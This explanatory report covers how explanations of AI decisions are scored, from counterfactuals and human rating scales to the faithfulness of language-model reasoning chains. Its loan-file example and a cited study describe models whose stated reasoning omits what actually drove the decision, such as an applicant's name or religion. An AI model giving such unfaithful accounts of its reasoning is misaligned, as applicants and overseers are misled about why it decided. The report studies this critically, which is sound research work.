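# Scoring explanations of AI decisions: human ratings, counterfactuals and stated reasoning

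## What an explanation score measures

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. It exists because many of these systems are "black boxes". A neural network can hold millions of internal numbers, and nobody, including its engineers, can tell from them why it rejected a particular loan application. Researchers have developed many methods for producing explanations, but the results vary in quality, so the explanations need to be evaluated too. *Unifying VXAI*, a review of the field by Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), points out that different methods can give conflicting explanations of the same decision, and that people tend to trust a prediction more when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation closely.

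An explanation score is a numerical grade for an explanation of an AI system's decision. It can come from human raters, a formula, or a test, such as counting how often readers of the explanation correctly predict what the system will do next. These methods can give the same explanation conflicting scores, and a small invented loan file can show why.

### One refused loan, explained three ways

A lender knows three things about an applicant: an income of 30 (thousand euros a year), a debt of 12 (thousand) and 2 missed payments. It computes

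score = 0.05 × income − 0.1 × debt − 0.5 × missed payments

and approves the loan at 0 or above. This applicant gets 1.5 − 1.2 − 1.0 = −0.7, so the lender refuses.

A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have to differ for the decision to change. Here it could be: "Your income is 30. With an income of 44 you would have got the loan." Each extra thousand of income adds 0.05, so 14 thousand more closes the gap of 0.7 exactly. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed this kind of explanation for automated decisions in Europe. Their example is almost the same, with an applicant who earned £30,000 and would have needed £45,000. By their definition, the explanation says that certain variables had values that led to the score, and that other values for those variables would have led to a different score if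 everything else had stayed the same. The lender can give this explanation without disclosing anything about how its system works.

One refusal has many counterfactuals. A debt of 5 would also have been enough, and so would a clean payment record (one missed payment instead of two still leaves the score at −0.2). Wachter and colleagues consider the smallest change that alters the outcome ideal, but they add that several different counterfactuals may help more than the single closest one, and that it matters whether the person can make the change. The applicant can pay down a debt, for example, but can't undo a missed payment.

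A drawn pathway is a tree, graph or flow diagram that shows the steps leading to a decision. For this file it shows the sum being built up:

```
start at 0
   |   income 30: add 1.5
   v
  1.5
   |   debt 12: subtract 1.2
   v
  0.3
   |   2 missed payments: subtract 1.0
   v
 -0.7   below 0: refuse
```

Every number in the diagram is correct, but the order of the factors affects how a reader interprets it. In the order shown, the missed payments seem to cause the refusal. If they came before the debt, the total would go from 1.5 to 0.5 to −0.7, and the debt would seem to cause it instead.

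In *Interpretability from the Ground Up*, Kim, Hardy and colleagues (2025) built a working system that grades short exam answers with the same kind of sum. A language model checks the answer for up to 15 components and marks each one absent, partly present or present. Each mark has a trained weight, and the system adds the weights and compares the total with a set of thresholds to assign the grade. The explanation shows these steps and an "if instead" line that gives the result recalculated with one mark changed, so it is both a pathway and a counterfactual. Over ten exam questions, the grader came on average within 0.06 of the best opaque system on a standard measure of agreement with human graders. The pathway shows the sum exactly, but not why the language model gave each mark.

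The third kind of explanation comes from language models themselves. Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and gives it the same file. Before answering, the model writes a reasoning chain (also called a chain of thought), which is step-by-step text leading up to the answer. It writes that an income of 30 is modest, that a debt of 12 is 40 per cent of it, that this leaves too little room for repayments, and that the lender should refuse. Then someone changes only the name on the file. The model now approves every time, writing that 40 per cent is a manageable share, and neither chain mentions the name.

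Real models show a milder version of this. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models pairs of loan applications that differed in one attribute. In one pair with identical finances, adding a sentence about religious affiliation changed the decision of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 from refusal to approval, and its two chains of thought described the same debt-to-income ratio in opposite ways. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision flipped. Names suggesting a minority background changed the approval rate of another model, QwQ-32B, by 2.2 points. These average shifts are small, and not every study finds one. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), also using paired loan applications,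 found no significant difference in approval rates between typically Black and typically White names. The invented model that always reverses itself is an extreme case, but it is useful because we know what drives its decision.

### Convincing and true are different properties

Most people would probably accept the reasoning chain, because loan officers do look at income and debt, and the arithmetic is right. But it leaves out the one thing that would have reversed the decision, so it is an incomplete account of why this applicant was refused.

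Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to readers, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what produced the decision. The chain is plausible but unfaithful. The drawn pathway for the lender's formula is faithful because it is the calculation itself, but a reader who dislikes negative decimals may find it unconvincing.

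A counterfactual can be true and still leave out what the applicant most needs to know. Anyone can check that the statement about an income of 44 is true of the formula. If the language model would also have approved an income of 44, the statement is true of the model too, but it tells her nothing about the effect of her name. "With a different name you would have got the loan" is also a counterfactual, and presumably the one she would most like to hear.

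Jacovi and Goldberg thought it dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind. They also argued that people cannot rate faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Ratings therefore measure plausibility, whatever raters are asked. A follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue.

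This argument seems right about people's opinions of an explanation, but it doesn't rule out using people to score one. Readers can use the chain of thought to predict what the model will do if the name on the file is changed. Their predictions can then be checked against the model's behaviour, regardless of how confident they were.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a fictional system that highlights the words supposedly behind each answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users quickly do better with this system because highlighted punctuation means the answer is wrong, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached any answer.

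Some researchers have concluded that usefulness deserves more attention. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) write in *From Plausible to Actionable* that language models' explanations of their own decisions are highly plausible, questionably faithful and potentially still a good basis for action. But they also write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and the loan file suggests why this limits how far such explanations can guide action. An applicant who believes the chain may pay off seven thousand euros of debt and apply again. Whether she then gets the loan depends on how the model actually treats debt, which she cannot learn from the chain.

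### How anyone could test for faithfulness

Nobody can compare an explanation directly with a model's "true reasoning", so tests must be indirect. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the tests in use.

The first assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, so an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model's own. The reasoning chain is unfaithful by this standard, because going by income and debt alone would give both versions of the file the same answer, and the model gives them different answers. The second assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar, so an explanation is suspect if it changes completely after a trivial edit while the decision stays the same. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others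 and that the parts contribute independently. A tester can then delete the supposedly important part and see whether the decision changes. This assumption holds exactly for the lender's formula, because the score is a plain sum.

A language model's response to an edited input is hard to interpret. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, that removing a comma can change an answer, and that a model may keep giving the same answer after the relevant words are removed, because it relies on what it learned in training. If a real model reversed one decision after one change of name, that would therefore prove little about it. The tester has to repeat the comparison many times. The same problem affects hint tests, which plant a cue in the input and check whether the model admits to using it.

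An explanation simplifies, so it loses information, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a determined critic will always find some input where the explanation doesn't match the model. They would rather measure degrees of faithfulness than demand a perfect match. A reasoning chain might be faithful enough for one kind of task but not another, or only for some inputs. For example, the chain about income and debt could be a fair account for files where the name makes no difference.

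### Three levels of evaluation

The most widely used way of sorting evaluations comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which predates this debate about language models. It divides evaluations by who takes part and how realistic the task is.

In what Doshi-Velez and Kim call application-grounded evaluation, real users do a real task. For example, loan officers might review actual refusals with and without explanations, and the score would be the share of wrong refusals they catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the result with how much an explanation written by a human helps. This kind of evaluation gives the strongest evidence that an explanation does its job, but it takes a lot of experts' time.

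Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task so that lay participants can do it. They might choose the better of two explanations, use an explanation to predict the system's output for a new input (forward simulation), or work out what change would produce a different output. With the loan file, a forward simulation could have participants predict the decision for an applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 12 and one missed payment. The formula gives 0.3, an approval. A reader of the pathway can work that out, but one who knows only that an income of 44 would have been enough has to guess, because they don't know how much a missed payment lowers the result. If asked which explanation they preferred, both readers might well pick the counterfactual, which is one sentence long.

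The last level, functionally-grounded evaluation, involves no people. It uses a formula as a proxy for quality, such as the number of steps in a diagram or, for counterfactuals, the size of the change they describe. Formulas are quick to apply and give the same answer every time. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered them most appropriate once experiments with people had shown that the measured property matters, and they wanted results at each level to inform the others.

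The levels do not rank scores from less to more faithful. Picking a favourite explanation and predicting an output are both human-grounded tasks, but only the second checks people's answers against the system. An explanation can help a loan officer make better decisions even if it is no truer than the highlighted punctuation marks. A formula-based test that deletes part of the input and measures how the output changes may come closer to measuring faithfulness than any survey, if its assumptions hold.

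### What goes into the number

Every explanation score depends on what question the evaluators asked, who or what answered it, and how the evaluators combined the answers. The forward simulation above shows the effect of changing the question. Herrewijnen and colleagues illustrate the effect of who answers with a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a layperson while a doctor spots its flawed reasoning.

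The method of combining individual results into a score gets less attention, although it can decide the outcome by itself. Suppose five people rate the loan explanations from 1 to 5. The counterfactual gets 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1, and the pathway gets 4, 4, 4, 4 and 3. The pathway has the higher average, 3.8 to 3.4, but the counterfactual has the higher median (the middle rating), 5 to 4. The choice of threshold can also change the result. Arcuschin and colleagues counted an influence as unmentioned if the model cited it in no more than 30 per cent of the flipped decisions. Religion, at 12.4 per cent, qualified, but it would not have with a limit of 10 per cent. They checked other thresholds and found their results fairly robust, because the model cited most influences either very often or hardly ever.

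### Terms and standards

Some authors separate "interpretability" from "explainability", while others use them interchangeably, as Zhong (2026) notes in *GFGE*. Jacovi and Goldberg use them interchangeably. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) call a model "interpretable" only if it is designed to be simple enough to follow, like the lender's formula, and use "explainability" for methods applied to a model after the fact. In a technical specification, the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) use "explainability" as the umbrella term for the property that lets a given audience understand the reasons for a system's behaviour. This report uses "explainability" in that broad sense. It uses "interpretability" for research into what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does, especially research on its internals. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the word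 similarly in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

A draft of the same specification, circulated in March 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025), distinguishes a "rationale", which identifies what affected the decision, from a "justification", which is information that would be sufficient to reach the decision, whether or not it played any part. An explanation may express either one, so the chain about income and debt in the loan file can pass as an explanation if it is a good enough justification.

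No standard explanation score exists. The ISO/IEC specification has a section on evaluating explanations, but it is meant to describe methods and advise on choosing among them. The engineering association IEEE approved a guide in February 2024 that includes performance evaluation. In November 2025, it authorised work on a stricter document, the *Standard for Requirements and Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which would set requirements for calling a system partially or fully explainable. That standard has not yet been issued.

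Researchers have no agreed way to score explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues collected 362 publications on scoring explanations without human participants, sorted the metrics into 41 groups, and found no consensus on which to use. In *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026) reviewed eleven surveys of the field and found the same metric name used for different definitions and different names used for the same property. They propose a form on which the inventor of a metric states what it should measure, what it assumes and how someone could game it.

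Moshkovitz and colleagues examined 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 56 per cent claimed to test faithfulness, 11 per cent included a user study, and 11 per cent formally defined what the explanation was supposed to achieve. A language model classified the papers and agreed with the researchers on 88 per cent of a sample of only 25 answers, so the percentages are rough. The count also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. In a separate survey of 34 researchers and practitioners who had worked with explanation methods, 44 per cent said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a challenge, and nearly a quarter had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

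## Surveys in which people rate explanations

The simplest way to involve people in scoring explanations is a rating survey, in which each person reads an explanation and marks how far they agree with statements about it, called items. The marks usually run from 1 to 5, 6 or 7. Researchers average the marks, first over the items meant to measure the same quality and then over the raters. If 24 people each answered eight items about the counterfactual for the refused loan, its score would be the average of 192 marks.

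Raters are often members of the public paid to fill in surveys on platforms such as Prolific. Some click through without reading, so researchers hide attention checks among the questions and discard the answers of people who fail them. Raters' knowledge also matters. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 studies and excludes 18 others because their participants lacked relevant knowledge, for example when people without medical training judged predictions of breast cancer.

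### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

Many researchers borrow their items from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues introduced in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018). The paper defines satisfaction as how well users feel they understand the system, whether or not they do. Users fill in the scale after working with the system, while independent researchers judge an explanation's "goodness" with a separate checklist.

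*Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) reproduces all eight items with their five-point scale. Users rate whether they understand how the system works, and whether the explanation is satisfying, detailed enough and complete. They also rate whether it tells them how to use the system, is useful for their goals, shows how accurate the system is, and lets them judge when to trust it. The items about accuracy and trust come closest to measuring faithfulness, but a persuasive false explanation could score well on both.

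Hoffman and colleagues started with nine items and showed them to 35 people at a meeting of researchers funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Each person marked every item as essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. Many of them were confused by the item about whether the explanation contained irrelevant details. Hoffman and colleagues dropped that item, which was the only one where agreement counted against the explanation.

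They then checked whether the scale could separate good explanations from bad ones. Experts wrote good explanations of things like cruise control and hurricane forecasts, and the researchers wrote bad versions that were sparse, partly irrelevant and in places wrong. Eight volunteers gave the good versions 42.75 points on average and the bad versions 30. The difference is in the right direction, but the sample is very small and the result fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The 42.75 average is also higher than eight five-point items allow, since they add up to 40 at most, so the volunteers must have used another version of the scale or another scoring method.

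An explanation that reads well but tells the user nothing is harder to mark down than one that is thin, rambling and wrong. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested such explanations on 189 people, who had to choose the best age for hypothetical Americans to start drawing Social Security, the state pension. They practised on ten cases and then did ten more without help. During practice, one group got no explanations. Another got "placebic" ones that added no information, for example that filing at 70 would bring this person the most in the long run. The last group got useful ones, for example that this person would live long and should therefore wait for higher monthly payments.

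In the test, people who had seen useful explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years for those who had seen empty explanations and 2.87 for those who had seen none. The advantage of useful explanations over none was statistically significant for the bonus money people earned, but not for the error in years. Yet the two groups that got explanations were similarly satisfied with the AI agent, with average ratings within half a point of each other on a seven-point scale.

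This result partly reflects the choice of items. Two of the three satisfaction items were about enjoying the agent, and only one mentioned its explanations. Participants also rated whether the explanations had helped them, but Shymanski and colleagues could establish neither a difference between the groups nor equality on those ratings. Participants who rated the explanations as more helpful tended to make smaller errors, with a correlation of about 0.3. Asking people whether an explanation helped is therefore probably better than asking whether they liked it, but it is a poor substitute for testing their performance. The Graphionale study, discussed later with the drawn pathways, also found a gap between ratings and performance.

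### When items agree and people don't

Studies that use a rating scale usually report its internal consistency, which is how closely the answers to different items move together. The standard measure is Cronbach's alpha:

alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the totals)

Here k is the number of items, and a variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose four people rate one explanation of the refused loan on three items:

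| Rater | Satisfying | Detailed enough | Complete | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The variances of the items are 2.5, 1.5 and 1.5, which add up to 5.5, and the variance of the totals is 14.5. Alpha is 3/2 × (1 − 5.5/14.5), or 0.93, close to the maximum of 1. It is high because each rater gives similar answers to all three items, even though the four raters have no common view of the explanation, which rater A loves and rater D can't stand.

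Published alphas for the Explanation Satisfaction Scale vary. Hoffman and colleagues reported 0.86, *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) gives 0.746, and *Explainable AI for Well-Being Prediction From Lifestyle Data* gives 0.91. The HRI Scale Database, a collection of questionnaires for human-robot interaction research, suggests a minimum of 0.80 in *How the guideline works*. It also recommends two steps that a high alpha can't replace: testing on new participants whether the items measure one thing or several, and comparing the scale with other measures.

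People may dislike an explanation simply because they think the prediction is wrong. In the well-being study, whose system predicted people's well-being from their habits, the researchers therefore also had participants fill in a well-being questionnaire. They accounted for the size of the prediction error when they compared the satisfaction scores.

Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which different people agree when they score the same explanation. One way to measure it is the share of the variance in single ratings that comes from differences between the explanations. If those differences have a variance of 0.2, and different people's ratings of the same explanation have a variance of 1.8, the reliability of a single rating is 0.2 / (0.2 + 1.8), or 0.10. At that level, one person's rating barely helps predict another's.

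The average of many such ratings can still be fairly stable. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over n raters when a single rater has reliability r:

reliability of the average = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With 24 raters and r = 0.10, this is 2.4 / 3.3, or about 0.73. The variances give the same result, since averaging over 24 people reduces the variance of 1.8 to 0.075, and 0.2 / 0.275 is also about 0.73. If another 24 people rated the same explanations, their averages should correlate at about 0.73 with the first group's. With five raters per group, the expected correlation would be only 0.36, and reaching 0.80 would take 36 raters.

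The formula works for items as well as raters, so it is useful for checking published figures. Hoffman and colleagues reported an average correlation of 0.71 between their eight items and an alpha of 0.86. One of these figures is probably a mistake, because eight items with that correlation should have an alpha of about 0.95, and an alpha of 0.86 fits an average correlation of about 0.43.

The calculation assumes that the raters' errors are independent and cancel out. If all 24 people accept the language model's explanation about income and debt, and none of them suspects that the name on the file mattered, the average will be high and very reliable but useless as a measure of faithfulness. A stable average may also match the opinions of few individual readers. With a single-rater reliability of 0.10, a lender that always sends the explanation with the best average would still send many applicants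 one they dislike.

### CounterEval: thirty counterfactuals and eight ratings

The most detailed survey of counterfactual explanations discussed here is CounterEval, a public dataset that Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2024) present in *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*. They wrote 30 scenarios based on the output of counterfactual algorithms, using standard datasets on topics such as income and diabetes. They altered some of the outputs to widen the range of quality. Some explanations asked for a change nobody can make, such as a different age, and others contradicted themselves or left obvious gaps. The researchers never made the wording unclear on purpose, so that people could judge everything else.

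After a pilot with 15 volunteers, the researchers recruited 206 adults through Prolific. Each person saw all 30 scenarios in random order and rated each one on eight criteria, always in the same order. This took 42 minutes on average, or about ten seconds per rating, including the time to read the scenario. The researchers used a hidden attention check and looked for very fast answers, suspiciously uniform patterns, and implausible ratings, such as rating a change of birthplace as feasible. They removed ten people who had failed several of these checks, which left 196.

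| Criterion | What raters judged | Mean | Lowest and highest scenario average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall satisfaction | The scenario explains well how to get a different outcome | 3.02 | 1.40 to 5.21 |
| Feasibility | The suggested actions are practical and realistic | 3.27 | 1.34 to 5.11 |
| Consistency | The parts fit together without contradiction | 3.69 | 1.77 to 5.43 |
| Completeness | The explanation is enough to explain the outcome | 3.38 | 1.78 to 5.33 |
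| Trust | The rater believes that the changes would work | 3.16 | 1.42 to 5.32 |
| Understandability | The rater understood the phrasing | 4.82 | 3.92 to 5.58 |
| Fairness | The explanation is unbiased and avoids sensitive features | 3.89 | 1.61 to 5.42 |
| Complexity | The level of detail is right (−2 too simple, 2 too complex) | −0.26 | −1.03 to 0.84 |

All criteria except complexity use a scale from 1 to 6.

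In one scenario, the system predicts that a 31-year-old has an increased risk of diabetes. According to the explanation, the person would need to lower their glucose from 173 to 130 and raise their insulin from 160 to 181 to avoid this result. A note next to the scenario gives the normal range for insulin as 16 to 166, so an attentive rater will notice that the recommended insulin level is above this range.

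The rater then says whether they believe these changes would bring about the desired outcome. If the outcome is a different prediction, anyone with access to the system could check by entering the new values. The raters have no access, so they rely on what they know about diabetes. The system may well have learned a strange rule about insulin, in which case the explanation is true and deserves a low "trust" rating only as medical advice. The rating therefore measures plausibility, although the item is worded as if it tested whether the explanation is true.

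### One real quality or a general impression

Domnich and colleagues found that almost all the criteria rose and fell together. Every pair was significantly correlated except complexity and fairness, and all the other criteria correlated positively with overall satisfaction.

A follow-up by Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025), *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, used the seven specific ratings to predict overall satisfaction. A linear formula accounted for about 76 per cent of the variance. With the other ratings held constant, each extra point of feasibility or trust was associated with about 0.36 more points of satisfaction, compared with 0.17 for completeness and less than 0.1 for each of the rest. Without feasibility and trust, the formula still accounted for 58 per cent of the variance, with completeness and consistency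 weighted most heavily. This would be expected if the ratings overlap a lot, because each can partly substitute for another.

Developers may be able to make users more satisfied by making the suggested changes more feasible, but predicting one rating from seven others is weak evidence for this. The same person gave all eight ratings within about a minute and a half. If someone is annoyed by an explanation and marks it down on everything, the formula will predict their satisfaction very well without showing what annoyed them.

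The follow-up also includes a factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated ratings. Feasibility, consistency, completeness, trust and fairness all belonged mainly to one dimension, which accounted for 40.5 per cent of the variance. Understandability largely formed a separate dimension, and complexity was almost unrelated to either. Domnich and colleagues conclude that people form an overall sense of whether an explanation is good instead of judging each quality separately.

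Ratings can also move together because people use scales differently. The follow-up found groups who generally rated high or generally rated low. If one person answers 5 to everything and another answers 2, any two criteria will correlate even if neither person sees a difference between the explanations. These habits can't fully explain the correlation, because the average ratings of the scenarios also moved together, and personal habits mostly cancel out in an average over 196 people.

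The other reason is that the qualities may occur together. A suggestion to change one's birthplace is infeasible, arguably unfair and unhelpful, so a careful rater who judged each criterion separately would also rate it low on all of them. The researchers built some of their scenarios around flaws like this. Every scenario with low fairness also got low satisfaction, which could mean that people care about fairness or just that the unfair suggestions were also impossible to follow.

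Raters clearly can tell some qualities apart. Every scenario scored at least 3.92 for understandability, including the one people found least satisfying, which averaged 1.40 for satisfaction. Complexity ratings are harder to interpret. The best rating is in the middle of the scale and both ends are bad, so complexity would correlate only weakly with satisfaction even if people cared about it a great deal.

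To find out how much of the overlap comes from a general impression, researchers would have to change one quality of an explanation and keep the rest the same. For example, they could show two groups counterfactuals that are worded identically, except that one suggests a higher income and the other a younger age. If the second group also found the phrasing harder to understand, a general impression would be affecting their ratings. CounterEval was not designed for such comparisons, so it can't settle the question. My guess is that both explanations are partly true. In practice, the eight scores seem to contain about three pieces of information: a general verdict, the clarity of the wording and the amount of detail.

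*Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a more careful questionnaire than CounterEval's. It covers five qualities, including the clarity of an explanation and people's satisfaction with what they chose, with at least two items for each. The researchers found that items about the same quality agreed with each other more than with items about other qualities. CounterEval can't be checked this way because it has only one item per criterion.

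In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) had 166 people compare two ways of explaining why a system had flagged a product review as fake. One highlighted the words that had most influenced the system. For the other, the researchers interviewed ten people about the cues they use to spot fake reviews, then had a language model write explanations around those cues. The written explanations had advantages in understandability, satisfaction, trust, persuasiveness and support for decisions. Because these criteria overlap, the results are probably not five independent successes. The researchers also designed the written explanations to match how people already think about fake reviews, so high ratings confirm that they are plausible but don't show whether the system used those cues.

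### Rating a language model's reasoning

People can rate reasoning chains in the same way. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) compared four kinds of reasoning text. Each kind led from a list of facts about a person to the answer to a question about events that overlapped in time. The first was the raw reasoning chain of DeepSeek's R1 model. GPT-4o-mini wrote the second and third, which were summaries of R1's chains and separate explanations of the answers. A conventional algorithm produced the fourth by picking out the relevant facts.

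Each participant saw five examples of one kind and rated them from 1 to 5:

| Item | R1's raw chain | Summary | Explanation | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| No major gaps ("faithfulness") | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Fits the given facts ("faithfulness") | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
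| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

Bhambri and colleagues call these figures medians, but they look like means, because the median of whole-number ratings would hardly ever be 3.46. The paper also gives two different numbers of participants. The introduction has five groups of 25, or 125 people, while the abstract, method section and appendix have four groups and 100 people. The results cover four kinds of text, which matches four groups, so 100 is almost certainly the right number for these ratings.

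R1's raw chains scored lowest on every quality, including "faithfulness". But the two "faithfulness" items are about gaps in the reasoning and agreement with the given facts, which a rater can judge from the text without knowing what the model computed. The results show how far this is from faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. The highest scores went to text that an algorithm generated and no language model had used to reach its answer. A different model wrote the summaries and explanations afterward. The lowest-scoring texts, the raw chains, were the only ones R1 wrote while working out its answers.

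The researchers also trained four small language models on each kind of text, to see which best helped them answer such questions. R1's chains gave the best accuracy in all of them except Qwen3-8B. The algorithm's texts, which people liked best, were among the least useful for training. A text can therefore be good training material and unpleasant to read, at least for short questions of this type and models of up to 8 billion parameters. This result is weak evidence about whether the chains are faithful, since a model could learn from them whether or not they reflect how R1 found its answers.

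### Models that stand in for raters

Surveys are slow and expensive, so some researchers train models to predict people's ratings. Domnich and colleagues did this with CounterEval. They averaged the ratings for each of the 30 scenarios on each of the eight criteria, then sorted the 240 averages into low, medium and high. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. GPT-4 got 63 per cent right without training on the ratings. After fine-tuning (further training on part of the ratings), two models from Meta's Llama 3 family reached 85 per cent.

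The test set had only 48 ratings, so 85 per cent means about 41 correct answers. The test was also rather easy, because the models could have seen the same scenario during training with its ratings on other criteria. Ratings on most criteria rise and fall together, so knowing that people found a scenario infeasible is a strong clue that they also found it unsatisfying. When the researchers held back six whole scenarios, accuracy fell to 81 per cent for the larger Llama model and from 85 to 74 per cent for the smaller one. The larger model was right about "trust" only half the time on these scenarios, even though trust was one of the two best predictors of satisfaction. Newer models would probably do better, but they would still be predicting people's opinions.

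A model that substitutes for human raters inherits their limits. Of the 206 people in CounterEval, 77 per cent were under 35 and 88 per cent had no medical background, so a model trained on their average ratings gives a young layperson's view of an explanation about diabetes. The follow-up found that people with medical or machine learning experience tended to rate differently, which averaging hides. The researchers also fine-tuned a model on four individual raters, and it predicted three of them with about 90 per cent accuracy but the fourth with only 66 per cent. The model also has no more information about the system being explained than the raters had. If plausible stories misled them, it will learn to score such stories highly, and will do so more consistently than they did.

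*Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, by Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, describes a larger project of this kind, called PASTA. It covers image classifiers, whose decisions are often explained with a heat map of the areas that mattered. Twenty-four people answered six questions about such explanations, such as whether an explanation matched how they would explain the classification themselves. Collecting five ratings per question for each explanation produced about 633,000 ratings. The researchers then trained a network to predict the most common of the five ratings, and they call its output the PASTA score.

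On whether an explanation matched one's own, the best version scored 0.47 for agreement with the raters' most common answer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Individual raters scored 0.85. On whether an explanation was easy to understand, the scores were 0.24 and 0.73. This somewhat overstates the gap, because each rater's own answer helped determine the most common one, but the gap is still large.

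Kazmierczak and colleagues also tried using the PASTA score to improve explanations. When they used it to pick the best of several existing heat maps for each image, a formula-based measure of faithfulness was about the same as the average for all the methods (0.063 versus 0.058). When they generated new heat maps to maximise the PASTA score alone, the maps highlighted areas that hadn't mattered and left out others. In one of two examples, the PASTA score rose from 4.13 to 4.32 while faithfulness fell from 0.098 to 0.033. In the other, faithfulness hardly changed.

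## Formulas for scoring counterfactuals, compared with human ratings

Most research on counterfactual explanations involves no human raters. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 review by Keane and colleagues in which only 21 per cent of studies had evaluated a specific counterfactual method with users. Researchers usually score the explanations with formulas instead, for example by counting how many facts about the applicant would have to change. Developers build the same formulas into the programs that generate counterfactuals, so the choice of formula also affects which explanation an applicant sees.

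### The search for the nearest approval

Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals when lawyers disagreed about whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), due to apply from 2018, gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Wachter and colleagues argued that it contained no binding right to one, and that such a right would cover only fully automated decisions with serious effects. They also saw practical obstacles, since companies want to protect trade secrets and stop applicants from gaming the system.

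To get around this, they started from what a person might want to do with an explanation: understand the decision, contest it, or get a different one next time. A counterfactual can help with all three without explaining the system's internal workings. They wanted organisations to provide counterfactuals for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, even where the law didn't require it.

They also showed that a computer can find counterfactuals with the methods that engineers already use to train models. Training adjusts a model's internal weights to fit the data. The search for a counterfactual keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the applicant's data instead, looking for the altered file x′ that minimises

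λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real file, f(x′) is the system's output for the altered file, and y′ is the desired output. The squared difference penalizes outputs far from y′, and the distance d(x, x′) penalizes altered files far from the real one. λ (lambda) sets the weight of the first penalty relative to the second. The program raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to y′.

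For the refused loan, the target is a score of 0. Suppose only income may change and each extra thousand adds 0.01 to the distance. With λ = 1, the sum is smallest at an income of 42, where the score is −0.1 and the lender still refuses. With λ = 10 the best income is 43.8, and with λ = 100 it is 43.98. As λ grows, the best income approaches 44 without reaching it, so someone has to check that the final suggestion changes the decision. When Wachter and colleagues tried the method on diabetes data, they aimed for a risk score of 0.5 and got counterfactuals with a score of 0.51.

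The counterfactual also depends heavily on how one measures distance. Wachter and colleagues showed this with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They looked for changes that would bring each prediction to the average. One student had a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48. When they measured distance as the sum of squared differences, the program proposed an impossible grade average of −1.6 and an exam score of 45.9. Grade averages span only a few points, so a change that was absurd for a grade average counted as small on the scale of exam scores.

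They therefore recommend dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation and adding up the results. This deviation is the median distance of people's values from the median. Among debts of 4, 10, 12, 15 and 80, the median is 12 and the median distance from it is 3, and it would still be 3 if the last person owed 800. With this measure, the program kept the student's grade average the same and lowered the exam score to 32.4. Adding up absolute changes instead of squared ones also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

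### The EU court on "different data, different result"

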